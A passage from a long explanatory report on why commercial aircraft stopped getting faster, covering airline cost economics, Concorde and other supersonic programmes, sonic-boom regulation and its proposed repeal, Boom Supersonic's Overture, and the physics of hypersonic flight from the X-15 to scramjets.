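where p is the price of fuel, F the fuel burned, k the cost of a minute and T the flight time. Airlines enter the ratio k/p, called the cost index, into the aircraft's flight computer, which works out the cheapest speed. *A Surrogate Framework for General Cruise-Phase Optimization of Commercial Aircraft* (2025) describes minimising this combined cost as a cornerstone of the field.

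With fuel at $800 a tonne, the first increase in the example costs about $21 for each minute saved and the second about $276. If the airline leases the aircraft for $1 million a month and flies it 400 hours a month, the lease alone comes to $42 a minute, so only the first increase is worth paying for. Even then, the airline benefits only if it can use the minutes saved for more flying.

Airlines sell seats, so they compare costs per seat. With 290 seats, the second increase raises fuel burn from 124 to 141 kg per seat. Building larger aircraft was a much better way to cut costs. The 747-100 had 385 seats compared with the 707's 110, which spread the pilots' wages over more seats.

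The 747 also brought a new kind of engine, the high-bypass turbofan. Most of the air that its large front fan moves goes around the engine core, so the fan works like a fast propeller. *The Space Shuttle Decision* credits the design with high thrust, fairly low noise and excellent fuel economy. The economy comes from moving a lot of air gently, as the formula for propulsive efficiency shows:

η = 2 / (1 + Vⱼ / V)

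Here Vⱼ is the speed of the exhaust relative to the aircraft. At Mach 0.85, or about 250 metres per second, an early jet with an exhaust speed of 600 metres per second would turn 59 percent of the energy it gives the air into useful work. A turbofan with an exhaust speed of 350 metres per second would manage 83 percent, but its exhaust would be too slow to push an aircraft at Mach 2, which is about 590 metres per second. A large fan also adds drag at high speed, so the engines that made flying cheaper were less suited to supersonic flight.

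Airlines have had chances to buy faster subsonic aircraft. A contributor to the FlyerTalk discussion *Airplane speed* recalls that the Convair 990 of the early 1960s had a nominal cruise speed of 990 km/h and sold badly. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below Mach 1. It dropped the project the next year and developed the 787, which flies at ordinary speed and uses much less fuel. One view in the same discussion is that Boeing never seriously meant to build the Sonic Cruiser and announced it to distract attention from the Airbus A380. If so, its cancellation is weaker evidence of what airlines wanted.

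Passengers' preference for low fares also discouraged faster airliners. Until 1978 a federal board set fares on routes between US states, so airlines competed through service, including newer and faster aircraft. After Congress deregulated the industry, they could compete on price, and most leisure travellers bought the cheaper ticket. This helps explain why no airline later paid extra for a few more miles per hour, but speeds had levelled off twenty years before deregulation.

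### What improved instead

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new jets in 2019 burned 41 percent less fuel than new jets in 1970 for the same transport work. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* estimates more roughly that engines and airframes had become a third more efficient since 1970 at about the same speed.

Airliner range more than doubled, from 6,820 km for the first 707 to 15,700 km for the 787-8, according to Transport Geography. Longer range can shorten a journey more than a faster cruise would, because it removes stops. *Why your flight could take longer in the future* (Robson, 2025) gives the example of non-stop flights from London to Perth.

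The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the median American air fare had fallen by almost 40 percent since 1980, after inflation. The trend is less clear for discounted transatlantic tickets. A writer for AVweb paid $199 in 1971 for a round-trip youth fare from New York to Europe. In 2014 dollars that was $1,168, slightly less than a ticket might have cost that year.

Safety improved most of all. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The estimated risk fell 39-fold while cruise speed barely changed.

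### Proposals to fly slower

Some researchers now think airliners should fly slower. The Aviation Impact Accelerator, a research group led by the University of Cambridge, estimated that flying about 15 percent slower would save 5 to 7 percent of fuel. The estimate comes from *Five Years to Chart a New Future for Aviation* (2024), the group's plan for cutting aviation's climate impact. Frost (2024), in *Slower planes and contrail coordination*, and Shaw (2024), in *Planes should fly slower to reduce emissions*, both reported it.

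*Aviation Impact Accelerator (AIA)* (Miller et al., 2025) puts the extra time on an Atlantic crossing at about 50 minutes. Dividing 3,450 miles by each of the two speeds gives a difference of 65 minutes, so the report's figure probably allows for climb and descent, or for a shorter crossing.

The fuel saving depends on new aircraft. In an interview summarised in SimpliFlying's *Why Cambridge's Aviation Impact Accelerator believes the path to net zero*, Miller describes designing aircraft to fly at about Mach 0.72. At that speed a wing needs little or no sweep, so it can be longer and thicker, with a better lift-to-drag ratio. Existing airliners have wings and engines designed for higher speeds, so slowing them by 15 percent would usually take them below their most efficient speed.

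Studies of existing aircraft find much smaller savings. The Aviation Impact Accelerator's *Operational Efficiency Analysis* (2025), written for the British government, cites an MIT thesis which found that flying at the most fuel-efficient speed would cut cruise fuel by a median of 1.24 percent and a mean of 1.96 percent. ASCENT (2025), a US aviation research programme, studied flights that slow down in cruise to avoid circling at a busy destination. The slower cruise usually burned more fuel, but avoiding the wait saved enough fuel to make up for this.

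Robson says slower flying alone could cut fuel use by 50 percent by 2050. But Miller gives 50 percent as the upper limit for slower flying combined with conventional improvements, replacing aircraft twice as quickly, and using them on routes closer to the range they were designed for.

Slower flights would also cost airlines money. Robson notes that a return trip would take nearly two hours longer, which might raise fares, and that many leisure travellers would switch to a faster airline if only some slowed down. Miller thinks passengers would accept the extra time if it let them keep travelling. In the London–New York example, a 5 to 7 percent fuel saving is worth $1,400 to $2,000, or about $29 to $40 for each of the 50 added minutes. That is less than the lease cost of $42 per minute, so the airline would lose money by slowing down at fuel prices like today's, but could gain if fuel became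 much more expensive.

Other changes could save far more. The University of Oxford's *Global aviation emissions could be halved through maximising efficiency gains* (2026) describes a study that found emissions could fall by 50 to 75 percent if airlines used only the most efficient aircraft, fitted all-economy cabins and filled more seats. Airlines could cut emissions by about 11 percent immediately by using their most efficient existing aircraft on better-chosen routes.

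### The oil-price explanation

Airliner speeds were nearly flat for 13 years while oil was cheap. The 707 reached 897 km/h in 1958, and the DC-10 reached only 908 km/h in 1971, two years before the oil embargo of October 1973. The dates therefore don't fit the popular explanation that expensive oil stopped airliners from getting faster.

Cruise speeds also did not rise when oil became cheap again. Crude prices collapsed in 1986, and by 1990 fuel made up only 17.6 percent of US airlines' operating expenses, according to the National Academies' *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992). Boeing was then starting work on the 777, which cruises slightly slower than the 747.

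The London–New York example suggests why. Even with fuel at $200 a tonne, a quarter of the price used above, going from Mach 0.853 to 0.887 would cost $69 for each minute saved. At $3,200 a tonne, even the smaller increase from Mach 0.82 would cost $86 a minute, so an airline that values its time at $42 a minute would slow back down. Expensive oil can therefore explain a slowdown of a few percent, which adds about 15 minutes to an Atlantic crossing.

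## Supersonic airliners from Concorde to the 2020s

An airliner can get past the drag peak near Mach 1 by flying much faster. In the 1960s Britain and France jointly, and the Soviet Union and the United States separately, paid manufacturers to build supersonic airliners. Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg thought in 1962 that these aircraft would probably carry most future long-haul traffic. Two of the three designs flew, and only Concorde carried passengers for more than a year.

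### Three government programmes

| | Concorde | Tupolev Tu-144 | Boeing 2707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | March 1969 | December 1968 | None |
| Cruising speed | Mach 2 | About Mach 2 | Mach 2.7 (planned) |
| Seats | 100 | Up to 140 | 200–300 |
| Airline interest at its peak | 74 options | Soviet state airline only | 122 reservations |
| Aircraft built | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Passenger service | 1976–2003 | 1977–1978 | None |

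Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde in November 1962. They split the development cost equally and expected it to total about £160 million. By the late 1970s they had spent more than £1.1 billion, but British prices roughly trebled between 1962 and 1976, so the real overrun was much smaller than sevenfold. A new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964, but its lawyers warned that France could sue.

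Sixteen airlines took options on 74 Concordes. An option costs little to cancel, and Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up on 31 January 1973. The others followed over the next few years. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, ever operated their own Concordes.

The Soviet Tu-144 first flew two months before Concorde. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing the six people aboard and eight on the ground. Aeroflot began passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977 and stopped the following June, after 55 flights. The early engines needed afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, throughout the cruise, so the aircraft had barely enough range for a route of about 3,300 km.

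President Kennedy committed the United States to building an airliner larger and faster than Concorde in June 1963, the day after Pan Am announced its Concorde options. According to AVweb, Najeeb Halaby, who headed the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had warned that staying out of the market would be a "stunning setback". The FAA predicted that as many as 500 supersonic airliners would be sold by 1990. Boeing won the design competition with a plane whose wings swung back in flight, then found the mechanism too heavy and started again with a fixed wing.

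The US government was paying most of the cost of developing Boeing's supersonic airliner. Opponents objected to the subsidy, the sonic boom, noise around airports and possible damage to the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. Boeing then cancelled the aircraft. Six changed votes in the House would have reversed its decision, but Boeing would still have needed many more years of funding from Congress to bring the aircraft into airline service.

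### Wave drag and the lift-to-drag ratio

Pressure disturbances travel through air at the speed of sound. Ahead of a subsonic aircraft, they spread out and move the air gradually aside. They can't get ahead of a supersonic aircraft, so they pile up into shock waves, which carry energy away. The engines have to supply that energy by working against an extra force called wave drag.

For a slender body of the best possible shape, the wave drag is

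D = 128 q U² / (π l⁴)

where U is the body's volume, l its length, and q the dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the speed squared. Doubling the length while keeping the same volume cuts this drag to one sixteenth. Supersonic aircraft are therefore long, thin and cramped. Concorde was 62 metres long and seated 100 people in rows of four. The Boeing 787-9 is about the same length and seats about 290. The wing adds wave drag of its own, and part of that comes from producing lift, so designers cannot remove it by making the aircraft slimmer.

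Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment who helped develop Concorde's slender wing, gave a rule of thumb for the best lift-to-drag ratio that a designer could expect:

(L/D)max ≈ 4(M + 3) / M

The last column of the table uses this in the Breguet equation to give the fuel needed to move a tonne of aircraft one mile, relative to the fuel needed at Mach 0.85, assuming the engines are equally efficient at every speed.

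| Mach number | Best L/D | Relative fuel use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 18.1 | 1.00 |
| 1.7 | 11.1 | 1.64 |
| 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.81 |
| 2.7 | 8.4 | 2.15 |
| 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.27 |
| 5.0 | 6.4 | 2.83 |

Most of the fuel penalty comes from going supersonic at all. Flying at Mach 2 instead of Mach 0.85 takes 81 percent more fuel, and going from Mach 2 to Mach 3 adds another 25 percent. The formula ignores the drag peak near Mach 1, where a real aircraft does worse than the formula predicts.

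Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio in cruise was about 7.1, below the rule's value of 10. Its engines burned about 1.2 pounds of fuel per hour for each pound of thrust, more than twice as much as a modern turbofan, but they also pushed the aircraft more than twice as fast. These two effects nearly cancel in the Breguet equation, so Concorde's engines at Mach 2 were about as efficient as today's. The aircraft used so much fuel because of its drag and weight.

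If Concorde weighs 100 tonnes at the end of the London–New York crossing, the previous section's formula gives 55 tonnes of cruise fuel, or about 550 kg per seat, compared with 124 kg for the modern airliner. Concorde needed 2.4 times as much fuel to carry each tonne a mile, and it weighed 1.6 times as much per seat. Carrying the additional fuel accounts for the rest of the 4.5-fold difference.

Real flights used more fuel than this, because Concorde needed afterburners for take-off and to accelerate through Mach 1. Its tanks held about 95 tonnes of fuel, nearly a tonne for every seat.

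Concorde's fuel disadvantage was smaller when airlines were deciding whether to buy it. By the International Council on Clean Transportation's estimate of fuel savings since 1970, a new subsonic jet of that year would have used about 210 kg of fuel per seat on this crossing, and Concorde would have used 2.6 times as much. The disadvantage grew because subsonic airliners kept improving while Concorde didn't.

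### Concorde in service

British Airways and Air France began Concorde passenger flights in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. They added Washington that May and New York in November 1977, after a court fight over airport noise. Concorde had already crossed the Atlantic in 1973 at an average of 1,035 knots, by AI Impacts' figures, about twice the cruise speed of a modern airliner.

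The airlines also tried routes to Caracas, Singapore, Mexico City and Dallas, but gave them up. By the end, New York was the only year-round destination. Part of the difficulty was that Concorde could fly at most about 7,200 km, too little to cross the Pacific from Los Angeles to Tokyo without stopping.

Near the end of Concorde's service, a transatlantic round trip cost $10,000 to $12,000, according to AVweb. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* puts the fare at $20,000 in 2016 dollars, which is at least a quarter higher than AVweb's figure after adjusting for inflation. Boom is developing a new supersonic airliner, so it has some reason to make Concorde's economics look bad.

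Fuel explains only a small part of the high fares, although the company blames them on high fuel use. A round trip used about 1.1 tonnes of cruise fuel per seat. At $800 a tonne, far more than airlines paid in 2003, that would have cost under $900, less than a tenth of the fare. Doubling that to allow for climbing and empty seats still gives less than a fifth of the fare. Fares also had to cover separate spare parts, mechanics and pilot training for a fleet of only 14 aircraft. AVweb adds that the airlines thought passengers valued the trip highly and priced it accordingly.

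These fares did not repay the cost of development. The £1.1 billion spent comes to about £80 million for each of the 14 aircraft in airline service, more than three times the price of a Concorde in the late 1970s. If the manufacturers had sold 300, it would have been less than £4 million per aircraft. Low sales made the programme a financial disaster, and a small fleet was expensive to run, which gave other airlines another reason not to buy Concorde.

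An Air France Concorde crashed outside Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and the fleet did not return to service until November 2001. By then air travel had slumped. Nine aircraft were still flying in 2003 and were reportedly profitable or at least breaking even, but according to AVweb, the airlines faced high maintenance costs and the manufacturer would no longer support the aircraft. Both airlines retired their Concordes that year.

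### How a sonic boom forms

Every part of a supersonic aircraft that disturbs the air, such as the nose, wings and engine inlets, produces a shock wave. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) describes how these waves merge on the way down until only two remain, one from the nose and one from the tail. On the ground, the pressure jumps within a few milliseconds, falls steadily below normal, then jumps back. A graph of the pressure over time looks like the letter N, and people often hear a double bang.

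The shocks spread out in a cone behind the aircraft. Its half-angle μ depends only on the Mach number:

sin μ = 1 / M

At Mach 2 the shock cone makes an angle of 30 degrees with the flight path. The cone moves with the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, so everyone along that part of the route hears a boom, even hundreds of miles from where the aircraft passed Mach 1.

A sonic boom affects a strip of ground roughly one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of the aircraft's altitude. A supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles at 60,000 feet would therefore expose about 147,000 square miles. At the average population density of the mainland United States in 1960, an area that size held nearly 9 million people, and every later flight on the route would have exposed them again.

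Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the size of the first jump in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde's was about 2 psf, or one thousandth of normal air pressure. Flying higher or making the aircraft longer or lighter weakens the boom. But holding up the aircraft's weight creates part of the boom however well designers shape the body, so a large airliner is harder to quieten than a small jet.

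### The Oklahoma City tests

In 1964 the FAA tried to find out how many sonic booms Americans would accept. Military jets made 1,253 over Oklahoma City in six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). There were usually eight a day, all in daylight, starting at seven in the morning. The planned overpressure rose from about 1.5 to 2 pounds per square foot, close to what a supersonic airliner would produce.

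Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center questioned nearly 3,000 residents three times during the tests. The share who said they could live with eight booms a day fell from more than 90 percent early on to 73 percent by the end. The FAA received about 15,000 complaints and 4,900 damage claims, mostly for cracked plaster and broken glass. In the first 14 weeks, 147 windows broke in the city's two tallest buildings.

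Nearly three quarters of residents still accepted the booms, a result that supporters of supersonic transport could cite. But Oklahoma City was likely to be more tolerant than most cities, because it had a large Air Force base and an FAA centre, and many families depended on aviation for their income. Residents also knew the schedule, had no booms at night, and could expect the tests to end, so they might have found a real airline service harder to accept.

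The interviews also cannot show why support fell from 90 to 73 percent. The booms grew stronger during the tests, so people may have objected to their strength or grown tired of hearing them. If people were growing tired of them, support would have fallen further in a longer test. Even if only 27 percent of people objected, a single route from New York to Los Angeles would expose more than two million people to booms they didn't want to hear.

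### The ban of 1973

The FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States in 1973. The FAA explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce a limit. The agency wanted to protect people on the ground and did not object to supersonic speed itself. It also noted that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without their booms reaching the ground.

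In 1978 the agency extended the rule to booms from aircraft still over the ocean. Some of Concorde's shock waves travelled upward, bent back in the upper atmosphere and came down on the American coast. These secondary booms were much quieter and often easier to notice indoors, as vibrations.

A company could still apply for a permit to test a supersonic aircraft in a limited area. By mid-2026 the FAA had granted only four such permits: to Scaled Composites in 2003 for the rocket plane SpaceShipOne, to Gulfstream in 2010, to Boom Supersonic in 2024 and to Hermeus in 2026 for an unmanned aircraft.

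### Supersonic flight without a boom on the ground

Temperature makes it possible to fly slightly faster than sound without sending a boom to the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a shock wave descending into warmer air bends upward, much as light bends when it passes between materials. In still air, the angle θ between the wave's path and the horizontal follows

cos θ = a / V

where a is the speed of sound at that height and V is the aircraft's speed. As the wave descends, a increases and the path becomes flatter. When a equals V, the path is horizontal, and the wave turns back up. If V is below the speed of sound at ground level, this happens before the wave arrives.

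Engineers call this Mach cutoff. The standard speed of sound is 661 mph at cruising height and 761 mph at sea level, so the highest usable Mach number is 761/661, or 1.15. A headwind raises that number and a tailwind lowers it, but the limit on ground speed stays near 761 mph. The ground speed limit is lower on cold days and over high ground.

Boom Supersonic demonstrated Mach cutoff on 10 February 2025 with the XB-1, a small piloted test aircraft that had first flown faster than sound two weeks earlier. NASA had already tested the technique with military jets. People below may still hear what NASA called a low rumbling, about as loud as background street noise.

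Mach cutoff provides about half of the time saving of flight at Mach 1.7. Over the 2,450 miles from New York to Los Angeles, ignoring wind, climb and descent, an airliner would take 4 hours 21 minutes at Mach 0.853, 3 hours 13 minutes at 761 mph under Mach cutoff, and 2 hours 11 minutes at Mach 1.7. Mach cutoff also requires the airliner to cruise close to the drag peak, so the fuel penalty may be large.

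### NASA's X-59

NASA is trying to reduce the boom itself. Its X-59, built by Lockheed Martin, is nearly 100 feet long and carries only a pilot. Its shape is meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people below hear a soft thump. NASA expects the thump to measure about 75 perceived decibels, compared with more than 100 for Concorde's boom. A drop of ten decibels on this scale roughly halves the loudness, so the thump should sound at most about a sixth as loud as Concorde's boom.

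NASA's X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025, according to FlightGlobal. On its first supersonic flight, on 5 June 2026, it reached about Mach 1.1 (Wall, 2026, *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time*). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, which Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) describes as the conditions for its main mission.

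These flights tested how the aircraft handles and had little to do with its noise. An F-15 flew alongside, and its ordinary booms drowned out any sound from the X-59. This was still true on the 25th flight, on 21 August 2026, which lasted 72 minutes and reached Mach 1.2, according to Avi-Go's *NASA's X-59 Quiet Supersonic Aircraft Completes 25th Test Flight* (2026). NASA planned to begin measuring the thump later in the year, with recorders spread over 30 miles of desert.

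If the measurements agree with the prediction, NASA will fly the X-59 over towns and ask residents what they think of the sound. Regulators lack this information because the 1964 Oklahoma City tests used only loud booms. The results won't show whether manufacturers can make an airliner for 60 or more passengers equally quiet.

### The proposed repeal

President Trump ordered the FAA on 6 June 2025 to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with a noise standard. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). Under the proposal, an operator could exceed Mach 1 if it showed that the overpressure on the ground would never exceed 0.11 psf, about one eighteenth of Concorde's. The order gives the FAA until 6 June 2027 to issue final noise standards.

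Aerospace America points out that the proposed limit is a pressure reading and doesn't directly measure loudness or annoyance. The FAA based the 0.11 psf limit on NASA's Mach cutoff flights and a 1980 study of Concorde's secondary booms. At or below that level, only the low rumble and inaudible secondary booms remained. The limit therefore reflects what Mach cutoff can achieve. The agency says it lacks the data to determine how strong a boom people would tolerate.

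The proposal would prohibit flights whose booms exceed 0.11 psf, even if the booms are quiet. A shaped boom like the X-59's may exceed that limit and still be quiet, because gradual changes in pressure sound softer than sudden ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, plans a separate standard for low-boom aircraft but doesn't expect to finish it until 2031.

Airlines also need a rule on take-off and landing noise. The FAA intends to write one, and it expects no manufacturer to apply for certification of a supersonic airliner based on the first rule alone. The agency counts two companies developing civil supersonic passenger aircraft and assumes that five operators will seek approval within five years.

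Congress has considered writing the change into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to reverse. In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would permit supersonic flight if no boom reaches the ground. AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight* reports that the bill would also hold supersonic aircraft to the latest take-off and landing limits for subsonic ones. A Senate committee approved its own version that summer, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*.

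### Boom Supersonic's Overture

Boom Supersonic hopes to sell an airliner called Overture. It would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde and without afterburners. By Küchemann's rule, the lower speed raises the best possible lift-to-drag ratio from 10 to 11. The planned range is about 7,900 km, still too short for a non-stop flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo.

The company has had to develop its own engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and three other large manufacturers declined to take part, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In November 2026 engineers near Denver ran the engine's core, the central section where fuel burns, for the first time. It started on the second attempt and reached 6,500 revolutions per minute in a brief run. Blake Scholl, the company's founder, said his team had put the chance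 of starting it below 50 percent. The company hopes to test a complete engine in mid-2027.

The company will first sell the engine core in a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes the core as common to the turbine and the airliner's engine. InternetUA reports that the two machines will share more than 75 percent of their parts, and that the company wants the turbine to earn money and prove the core reliable before it powers passenger flights. The turbine business could pay for part of the engine's development even if few airliners sell, which may help with one of Concorde's problems.

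Boom Supersonic has collected 130 orders and pre-orders, from United, American and Japan Airlines. That is close to the 122 reservations for the Boeing 2707, which was never completed, and well above the 74 options on Concorde. Such commitments are weak evidence of demand as long as airlines can cancel them cheaply.

Boom has also delayed its planned start of passenger service from 2023 to 2029. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that this was "not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Aerion, an earlier company trying to revive supersonic travel, was promising business jets around 2015 for delivery by 2020, but it closed in 2021 without building one.

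### The dispute over the ban

Boom Supersonic accepts that Concorde had "unworkable airline economics" and thinks the Boeing 2707 would have been worse, with 300 seats to fill at very high fares. It argues that supersonic travel should have begun with business jets, which are smaller and easier to make quiet, and whose buyers will pay to save time. In its view, the ban on supersonic flight over land prevented companies from trying this, because business jets fly 75 percent of their miles over land. Dassault, Gulfstream and Cessna all looked at the market and decided that supersonic business jets made no sense under the ban.

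This argument works well for business jets but is much weaker for airliners, which could always fly supersonically over the ocean. British Airways and Air France abandoned most of their long Concorde routes, and no other airline bought the plane even for the Atlantic. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options about two months before the FAA issued the ban, but the agency had proposed it in 1970, so airlines had probably already taken it into account.

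The company also suspects that the government wanted to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, since a rule meant to reduce noise would have limited noise instead of speed. The FAA says it limited speed because nobody then knew how to set or enforce a noise limit. The 1964 tests support the agency, because the United States still hoped to sell its own supersonic airliner at the time and had good reason to find booms acceptable. Several European countries also banned overland booms, including some with no large airliner industry to protect.

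Critics of the revival worry more about fuel. In 2018 the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that a new supersonic airliner would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic aircraft on the same routes. In the best case, it would burn three times as much per passenger as subsonic business class, where seats take up more room. Carbon dioxide emissions rise in the same proportion. Supersonic aircraft also release water vapour and nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, where they can affect the climate and the ozone layer. Boom Supersonic replies that composite materials, better aerodynamics and turbofan engines make a small supersonic airliner profitable at business-class fares, but a profitable aircraft could still have very high emissions.

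The company says on the same page that there is a market for more than 1,000 such airliners "even without supersonic flight over land". If so, the lack of an aircraft cheap enough to operate, rather than the overland ban, has kept airlines from flying them.

### What repeal can test

Ending the ban on supersonic flight over land removes one possible obstacle but leaves fuel prices, airports and airline competition largely unchanged. Business jets provide the clearest test of whether the ban mattered, because the case that regulation held them back is strongest. If manufacturers start building supersonic models within a few years of a workable overland rule, the ban was probably what stopped them. If they still don't build them, high costs or weak demand would be a better explanation.

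If Overture enters service mainly on ocean routes, where the ban on supersonic flight over land never applied, its success would suggest that better technology or richer customers had made the difference. Failure on those routes would be little evidence of what airlines might have done with unrestricted flights over land.

The FAA's current proposal would only partly test the regulatory explanation, since an aircraft relying on Mach cutoff would be limited to about Mach 1.15 over land. If it sold poorly, manufacturers could blame that limit with some justification. For a fair test, regulators would have to let aircraft cruise over land at Mach 1.4 or more with a quiet boom, and they are waiting for the X-59's noise measurements before deciding how loud that boom may be.

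## Rocket planes and spaceplanes from the X-15 to the National Aero-Space Plane

Forecasters who extended the speed curve beyond supersonic airliners expected hypersonic aircraft next, and one was already flying in the early 1960s. The X-15, the rocket plane that still holds the speed record for crewed airplanes, flew for NASA and the US military from 1959 to 1968. American engineers spent much of the next three decades working on faster successors but never flew one with a pilot.

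### The X-15

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it at more than 500 mph, because the X-15's engine burned fuel too quickly for a take-off from the ground. The aircraft weighed 31,275 pounds at launch and 12,295 when the engine stopped, so three fifths of its launch weight was propellant. The engine ran for 80 to 120 seconds, and the pilot then glided for the rest of the 8- to 12-minute flight and landed at 200 mph on a dry lakebed. These figures come from NASA's *X-15 Hypersonic Research Aircraft*, which lists 199 flights by 12 pilots.

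The X-15's speed record rose quickly in 1961, from Mach 4.43 in March to Mach 5.27 in June and Mach 6.04 in November, according to NASA. At that pace the plane would have reached about Mach 20 by October 1967, but it reached only Mach 6.7 that month. By the end of 1961 it was already close to the speed engineers had designed it for, about Mach 7.

The X-15 spent a total of only 87 minutes above Mach 5 across all its flights, according to *Facing the Heat Barrier* (Heppenheimer, 2007), a history of hypersonic flight written for NASA. That averages 26 seconds per flight.

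The record flight badly damaged the aircraft. It carried extra fuel tanks, a coating meant to char and carry heat away, and a dummy scramjet, an experimental type of engine, under its tail. Shock waves concentrated the heat, which burned the dummy engine off its mounting and opened a hole in the lower fin. Nobody tried to fly an X-15 faster. Six weeks after the record flight, Michael Adams died when another X-15 went into a spin at Mach 5 and broke up. The last X-15 flight was in October 1968.

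### Why heat rises so fast with speed

Air that piles up against an aircraft's nose turns its energy of motion into heat. Its temperature there is roughly

T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the outside temperature in kelvins and M is the Mach number. If the outside air is at −56°C, the air at the nose reaches −25°C at Mach 0.85, 117°C at Mach 2, 334°C at Mach 3 and about 1,500°C at Mach 6. The formula runs too high at the top of this range, because very hot air molecules absorb energy by vibrating and eventually break apart.

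The rate at which heat flows into the nose rises even faster:

heat flow ∝ √(ρ / r) · V³

Here ρ is the density of the air, r the radius of the nose and V the speed. Doubling the speed at the same height multiplies the heat flow by eight. Designers can reduce the heat flow by making the nose blunter, which adds drag, or by having the vehicle fly in thinner air. A rocket can leave the dense air before it reaches its highest speeds, but an air-breathing engine has to stay where there is enough air to burn its fuel.

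The skin usually stays cooler than the air at the nose because it radiates heat away. Even so, each large increase in speed has required a different material.

| Vehicle | Speed | Temperature | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | Mach 2 | About 120°C at the nose | Aluminium |
| SR-71 | Above Mach 3 | Above 260°C over most of the skin | Titanium |
| X-15 | Mach 6 | 650°C | Inconel X, a nickel alloy |
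| X-43A, uncrewed | Mach 10 | 1,980°C at the nose | Carbon composite on the tail edges |

Heat weakens metal and makes it expand unevenly. The X-15's skin buckled, and each buckle disturbed the airflow and created a new hot spot. On the first flight past Mach 6, a buckled window frame cracked the heat-resistant glass. This Day in Aviation quotes the X-15 pilot Milton Thompson, who wrote that parts of the aircraft glowed cherry red and that it "popped and banged like an old iron stove".

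Engineers solved these problems one at a time, with extra expansion slots, more rivets and titanium window frames. But the X-15 survived partly because its flights were short, so its thick skin had to act as a heat sink for only a few minutes. An airliner crossing an ocean at Mach 6 would need a structure that could withstand the heat for an hour or more on each of thousands of flights.

### Scramjets and the climb to orbit

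An ordinary jet engine compresses air with spinning blades before burning fuel in it. At around Mach 3 the aircraft's motion can compress the air instead, so a ramjet needs no blades. It slows the air to below the speed of sound, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand. Above about Mach 5, slowing the air this much heats it so much that the engine is hard to cool. At still higher speeds the air molecules start to break apart, and burning fuel adds little heat.

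A scramjet, short for supersonic combustion ramjet, avoids this by keeping the air supersonic all the way through.

1. The underside of the aircraft's nose and the engine inlet compress the air with slanting shock waves, which slow it only partly.
2. A short duct called the isolator stops pressure from the burning fuel from disturbing the inlet.
3. Injectors add hydrogen, which has to mix and burn almost instantly. Air moving at 10,000 feet per second would cross a 60-foot engine in six thousandths of a second.
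4. The gas expands through a nozzle and leaves faster than the air came in.

The thrust is approximately

F = ṁ · (Vₑ − V)

where ṁ is the mass of air passing through each second, Vₑ the exhaust speed and V the flight speed. Burning hydrogen with all the oxygen in a kilogram of air releases about 3.5 megajoules, however fast the aircraft is going. But the energy of motion in that kilogram, as it meets the engine, grows with the square of the speed. It is about 0.4 megajoules at Mach 3, 1.6 at Mach 6 and 6.3 at Mach 12. At high speed the engine therefore adds a modest amount of energy to a very energetic stream, and small losses can cancel the gain.

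Heppenheimer gives typical figures for three aircraft designs. Gross thrust is the push from the exhaust, and ram drag is the force needed to take in the air. The last column shows how much of the difference between the two would disappear if gross thrust were 5 percent lower than expected.

| Speed | Gross thrust (lb) | Ram drag (lb) | Difference (lb) | Lost to a 5% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
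| Mach 3 | 123,000 | 54,500 | 68,500 | 9% |
| Mach 6 | 330,000 | 220,000 | 110,000 | 15% |
| Mach 12 | 2,100,000 | 1,950,000 | 150,000 | 70% |

The remaining thrust has to overcome drag on the rest of the aircraft and accelerate it. An error that would slightly reduce the performance of a Mach 3 aircraft could stop a Mach 12 aircraft from flying at all.

Reaching orbit in a single stage adds a weight problem. A scramjet is attractive because it saves the weight of much of the oxygen that a rocket carries. But it produces no thrust on the runway, so the vehicle needs another means of propulsion at low speed and a rocket for the final climb. Liquid hydrogen is only one sixteenth as dense as liquid oxygen, so its tanks are large, and a large body has more drag and more skin to protect from heat. The vehicle must also carry its wings, landing gear and empty tanks to orbit, while a conventional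 launcher drops its empty stages.

### Dyna-Soar and Aerospaceplane

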